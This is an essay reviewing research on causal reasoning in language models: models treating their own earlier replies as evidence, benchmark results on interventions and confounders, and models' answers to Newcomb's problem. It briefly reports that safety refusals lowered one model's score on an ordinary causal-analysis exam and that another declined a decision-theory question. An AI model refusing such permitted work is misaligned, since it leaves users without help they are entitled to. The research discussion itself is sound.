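Suppose that half of a driver's recorded laps took place on dry roads and half on ice, but the recordings aren't labeled by road condition. The driver was fast on 80% of the dry laps and 10% of the icy ones. A request for a fast lap raises the predictor's probability that the road is dry from 50% to 89%. The predictor will then take the corners much as the driver took them on dry roads, even though the request has no effect on whether the road is icy.

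Here, requesting success misleads the predictor about a fact that was already settled, whereas in the gambling task it misled the predictor about future luck. A text prompt that presupposes success can cause both errors.

### Models that reread their own replies

An assistant's input usually includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food AI what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer says the menu has tacos, and the AI agrees, but it answers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. People who say that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually read the menu, so their statement is evidence about what it contains. A predictor that treats its own earlier answer as the same kind of evidence becomes more confident in it, even though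 the answer was a guess.

Let the user write x₁, the model x₂ and the user x₃, and let θ stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't. Ordinary conditioning weights each possible θ by

P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Treating x₂ as an intervention removes the third factor. The model's words still appear in the last factor, because the user's reply may make sense only as an answer to them.

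Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how much a model's own answer influences it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it choose again, usually after advice from another (fictitious) model. When the first answer was hidden, the model changed its mind 32.5% of the time. When it could see the answer, it changed its mind 13.1% of the time, and never without advice. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, although the answer contained only what the model itself had produced.

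A self-delusion would look like this, but a tuned model may also have learned that a good assistant is consistent. Models don't always favor their own words, since Kumaran and colleagues found that they gave advice against their first answer more weight than Bayes' rule warrants. The AI in the imagined conversation has both faults, because it gives in to the customer at once and then returns to its first answer.

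Ortega and colleagues stress that delusions arise only when there is a hidden confounder, and that the effect will be small if the conversation reveals nearly everything the expert knew. One might therefore expect a model to avoid such delusions on a task whose instructions leave nothing out.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a number for each word in a list. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured whether it did the next addition correctly from whatever total it had reached. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were just as susceptible.

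The instructions fully specify the sums, but not how careful the person doing them is. Somebody who has made many mistakes will probably make another, so it is correct to predict one. The prediction does harm only because the model also uses it as the next answer. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model continues its context in the most likely way and drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

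Easier steps may be safer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family kept an accurate count when each step added only one.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. The models also don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work out each answer afresh. Removing old turns from the history helped the other models, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

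Real conversations contain similar errors. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a second model look for turns where GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from its earlier replies. The second model flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to the first.

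For 96 of the flagged turns, Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new answers had the problem, so the length of the history did not cause it. This result is less surprising because the replacement also removed anything the model could have carried over. It also doesn't show whether the model had treated its old replies as evidence or merely copied them. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

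A model that can solve a problem may still fail it after reading wrong answers attributed to the model. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models read two such answers before attempting spatial puzzles. GPT-4.1's initial accuracy on a puzzle hardly predicted whether it would still solve it, with a correlation of 0.13 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73.

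A model's own words are still sometimes worth trusting. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can't learn from its own actions, only from their effects. This holds for an ideal reasoner, which has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows, but a real model that has spent a thousand words on a calculation and written down the result has learned something and should use that result later. An agent that has read a file and noted what it says should also trust the note, because the contents of the file caused the note. An agent's log may contain such notes next to guesses in the same confident tone, and a later reader can confuse the two unless the agent also recorded where each statement came from.

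When Huang and colleagues deleted the whole history, the quality of the answers fell substantially. Keeping the user's messages and replacing each of the model's replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as the full history, and sometimes better. In math problems that users revealed a piece at a time, leaving out the model's own replies recovered part of the accuracy the model had lost by answering too early.

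## Whether a model trained on text can tell seeing from doing

A user who wants to know the effect of a price can ask, "What would happen to our sales if we charged $8 everywhere?" instead of writing a story about a customer. The question makes clear who sets the price. People disagree about whether a language model can answer it, because a model learns mostly from text that others have written and can't try anything out while it learns.

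Answering such a question is a different ability from continuing a story about an action without changing the facts behind the action, such as the kind of shop. Researchers who study causal reasoning in language models have mostly tested whether models can answer questions.

### Why more text might not help

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention, and counterfactuals, such as whether a particular smoker would have stayed healthy without smoking. Data from one level generally don't settle questions at higher levels, so the same table of drink purchases could reflect either airports or an impression of luxury. Pearl concluded that a system that only fits observed data stays on the lowest level, whatever it optimizes. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that they learn P(Y | X) from a fixed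 body of text, whereas an agent needs P(Y | do(X)).

In 2022, AI safety researchers made a similar argument about scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and larger networks. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. Suppose people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days. They buy ice cream on 60% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days, whatever they are wearing, so handing somebody a pair of shorts has no effect on whether they buy ice cream. In a town where a fifth of the days are sunny, P(ice cream | shorts) is 35%. In a town where four fifths are sunny, it is 57%. A model that learns from equal amounts of data from both towns, but sees neither the weather nor the name of the town, will estimate 50%, which is wrong in both places. More data of the same kind won't change that figure.

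Mistaking correlation for causation is harmless while the model only makes predictions about people like those in its data. It matters once the model can act. For example, if the model hands out shorts to sell ice cream, wearing shorts will no longer predict buying ice cream as well as it did in the data.

One objection is that real text contains far more clues than this example does. A model can infer the weather from a mention of sunscreen, and a large network might represent the weather even if the text never mentions it. The pessimists reply that several hidden variables may fit the same data, so without labels or experiments the data can't show which one is right. Optimists add that the true causal structure is usually the most compact explanation of a large and varied body of text, so a model trained to predict all of it should eventually drop false structures. This is plausible, but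 it doesn't settle cases where two structures are equally simple and fit the text equally well.

Newer work gives the pessimists some formal support. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports a proof that common ways of adapting a model, including fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt, have limited ability to distinguish causal graphs that produce similar observational data. Its remedy is to ask an unmodified model many yes-or-no questions about whether setting one variable would change another, and to combine the answers with a separate program. This did 24% better on average than two kinds of fine-tuning. But it works only if the model already contains some information about interventions, which the pessimists doubt.

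*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token don't learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text, no matter how large the model or its training data. It proposes a training change that corrects this in an artificial world and, as a first demonstration, in question answering. But a pure predictor is often right to rely on mere correlations, as in diagnosis.

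### Text that reports experiments

The pessimistic argument assumes that text contains only observations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject this assumption in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Experimental results are still experimental when someone only reads about them, and the internet contains many such results, both in scientific papers and in accounts of people fixing their computers.

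In the lesion world, a predictor trained only on life stories can't find out that smoking is harmless. If its training text also included one report of a trial in which a coin decided who smoked and 14% of each group got cancer, it could learn the interventional answer without taking part in the trial. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the same point about textbooks, where a sentence about what happens when somebody clamps one part of a machine is a claim about an intervention.

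Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could learn to experiment from recordings alone. In each episode, a new causal graph connected five variables, A to E. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The system learned only by imitating recordings of this expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. They then let it act in graphs where D was the main influence on E. It discovered the new connection through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations, matched the expert's choices less closely than the system did.

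In another task, an object's color, shape or texture determined the reward, and the learner had to find out which. In some training data, the rewarded object stood out in all three features, so the outcomes could not show which one mattered. Learners that also had to predict a written explanation, such as one that attributed the reward to shape, later chose objects by whichever feature the explanations had named.

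Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, the model could find the answer when it was the third feature, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

These results show that a system can learn *how to find out* what an action does. The learners had to experiment when tested, and in a follow-up they could not succeed by watching alone. A user who types one question about prices gives the model no chance to experiment, so it can answer only from what it has read. The graphs were also small, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better.

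Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, study a case closer to the user's situation, because their model could not experiment at all. They invented a simple language for describing 59,049 small causal systems, each with four variables. Some strings in the language gave noisy measurements, usually taken after somebody had set one or two of the variables, and others answered counterfactual questions about a system. For 1,000 of the systems, the model saw only the measurements during training, so it could not have memorized the counterfactual answers. It still answered counterfactual questions about these systems as accurately as about the others, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average.

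Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for representations of the causal systems inside the model. They could partly infer from its internal activity how strongly each variable affected the others. In one example, they altered that activity to represent a connection the system didn't have, and the model's answers changed to those that would be correct if the connection existed.

This refutes the claim that a system trained to predict text can never get beyond association. But the invented language has one symbol for observing a value and another for setting it. English often doesn't mark the difference, as in the prompt about the $8 drink, so a model trained on ordinary text has to learn it from much vaguer clues.

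### When the prompt contains both kinds of evidence

Even a model that has learned to use experimental results may not use them if the prompt also contains a misleading correlation. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial worlds where a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raised Y. Each prompt contained a few records from one world and a question about what Y would be if somebody set X to a given value. The records were observations, results of setting X, or a mixture of both. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of prompt and tested all three on the same 50 worlds.

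| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The question always concerned an intervention and always had the same form. The evidence in the prompt, not the wording of the question, therefore reversed the answer. (Chance could account for the four errors in the last row, because with so few noisy records even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time.)

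Xun then deleted the observations from the prompts of the model trained on both kinds of record. The model got the direction right in seven of the nine worlds tested this way. Doubling the number of interventional records without removing the observations did not help. In another test, every prompt had four interventional records. The model got the direction wrong in 1 of 37 worlds when the prompt also had one observation, and in 11 of 37 when it had four observations. The model had learned to use interventions, but enough observations stopped it from doing so. Xun points out that copying the correlation is reasonable, because most pairs of variables in these worlds had no confounder.

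However, raising X raised Y in all 50 worlds, so a model could have got a perfect score by always predicting an increase. When Xun gave the models problems from another source in which some effects were negative, they mostly predicted increases. Xun therefore trained new models on worlds with effects in both directions. There, the model with only interventional records still inferred the direction from them, while the model with both kinds of records predicted almost no effect.

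Most of these models were tiny, with about 26 million parameters. At 0.93 billion parameters, the model with both kinds of records still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds, while the model with only interventions got it wrong in 3 of 50, though both predicted much weaker effects. Xun did not test English prompts or commercial assistants. Still, a seller who pastes in years of sales records alongside the results of one pricing experiment might get an answer based on the wrong set of numbers.

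### Asking models causal questions

Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described a causal graph to models and asked how an intervention would change it. When the variables had random letters for names, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100%, depending on the graph and the intervention, and LLaMA-2 between 16% and 69%. When the variables were familiar causes and effects, chosen so that a remembered fact would suggest the wrong answer, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on the two-variable graph fell to 57%, compared with 90% for familiar names not chosen to mislead. Kasetty and colleagues later extended the tests to six models and again found the GPT models promising.

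These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, a widely used program from 2023 that generates yes-or-no causal questions. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that these high scores are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they seem. Many of CLadder's questions about interventions give two conditional probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely. A model can nearly always answer correctly by checking which probability is larger. A model that treats P(Y | A) as if it were P(Y | do(A)) can therefore score well on these questions, even though the test should detect that mistake.

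When Clarke and colleagues removed the causal graph and the background description from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. This alone is weak evidence, because a good reasoner without the graph might also rely on the two probabilities. The models also stayed 11 to 21 points above chance when some or all of the numbers needed for the answer were missing, which is stronger evidence. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from reliably right to almost always wrong.

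A simple classifier that used only surface features of the questions reached 87% on CLadder after training on examples. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the language models also learned surface patterns from the many copies of CLadder online. On a similar test called CounterBench, leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. But the classifier scored 79% there without further training, so CounterBench may also have exploitable patterns.

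Familiar variable names can also help a model. *Caliper* (2026) reports that replacing CLadder's variable names with neutral ones lowered the accuracy of five small open models on questions about interventions from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on questions about observations did not show such a drop, but it was close to the level of guessing.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal graph and every number the model needs. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can carry out a calculation that somebody else has set up. A seller usually needs the model to notice that there is a confounder, which CLadder doesn't test.

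Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, a benchmark paper presented at ICLR 2026. They gave ten models datasets containing common statistical traps. The easiest version of a question named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, earning 41% of the available points when it answered directly and 43% when it could write code to analyze the data. Its direct score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest, where it scored 33% with code. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the available points.

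A separate demonstration used the same data but described a drink as either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the first healthy and the second harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink healthy every time.

Those models are old by the standards of late 2026. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested much stronger ones, giving them an invented story and a table of noisy data and letting them run their own analyses. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly based on how easily water drains through their soil. Drainage, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion. Some effects in such stories can't be calculated from the data, and the correct response is then to decline to give a figure.

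Every model inferred the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in whether they correctly identified what could be concluded from the graph. Leban and colleagues ran each exam three times, and the table shows how many tasks each model got right every time. It counts only tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to decline.

| Model | Realistic exam (34 tasks) | Hard exam (97 tasks) |
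|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41% | 32% |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam, and the hard exam left out stories that the model had refused in a trial run. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could reveal an effect when they couldn't. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The best current models can therefore often tell seeing from doing when asked, but many still give a number too often when the question can't be answered.

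### A correct answer and a biased story

These benchmarks all test whether a model can answer a causal question, not whether it can continue a story without inferring a confounder. A model might answer correctly that airports charge more for drinks and that raising the price would reduce sales, but still continue a story that opens with an $8 drink by putting the customer next to a departure gate. The two are consistent, because an expert on causation who had to guess where an $8 drink was on sale would also guess an airport.

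The experiments with simulated customers and voters provide evidence about the second ability. The five models that reproduced human responses to prices only when given a description of the experiment evidently had some of the knowledge they needed, but did not apply it when given the story alone. Better reasoning may even worsen this problem, if Lin and colleagues are right that stronger inference makes simulated people change more.

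A model that reasons before it writes could connect the two abilities by noticing that the user is probably planning to set the price, and then choosing the shop before it considers the price. One could test this directly by giving one model the same facts for two tasks, stating the effect of the price and writing a few hundred customers at each price. If its answer was right but the customers at $8 were mostly travelers, the model would understand interventions without simulating them. Similarly, a model in conversation might define an intervention correctly and still treat its own earlier guess as evidence.

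### What models say about Newcomb's problem

Asking a model which decision theory it accepts may not show how it treats its prompt. In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem to seven assistants, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven chose one box. Six chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, though Kimi K2.5 had little confidence in its answer. The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to answer that problem because the question asked for its "personal" answer.

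This combination fits functional decision theory, which came up in some models' answers, and EDT with the tickle defense. It doesn't fit simple EDT, which would abstain from smoking, or CDT, which would take both boxes.

The author then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1 million to $1,001, and DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. EDT recommends this switch, although the author regarded it as a sign that the two models had not been reasoning from principle. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99 for taking one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01 for taking both. DeepSeek did this calculation and chose accordingly. Grok got about the same numbers and still took one box.

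The survey was informal, as its author acknowledges. The questions came one after another in the same conversation, and small changes in wording altered the models' confidence. The models may also have been repeating a view popular among people who discuss these problems online.

Training can change such views without anyone intending it. In another 2026 experiment, researchers had Kimi K2.6 play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. EDT tends to favor cooperating with a copy, because a player's own choice is strong evidence of what the copy will choose. CDT favors defecting, because it earns one more point whatever the copy does.

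The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the group cooperated, the cooperating answers would average −0.07 points and the defecting ones 1.07. Training therefore favored defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that CDT is the correct theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The researchers don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training, which doesn't use games like this one.

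None of this shows how a model treats its prompt. EDT and CDT are theories of choice, and they agree about forecasts. A causal decision theorist who hears that a stranger in the lesion world smokes should put the stranger's risk of cancer at 27.5%, as an evidentialist would. A model that sincerely accepted either theory could therefore continue the story of the smoker with cancer in 27.5% of its samples. A model's answer to a question about Newcomb's problem is also a continuation of a prompt, and it reflects what the model has learned an assistant should say about decision theory. To find out what a model infers from a sentence about smoking, a user has to run the story with and without that sentence and see what else changes.
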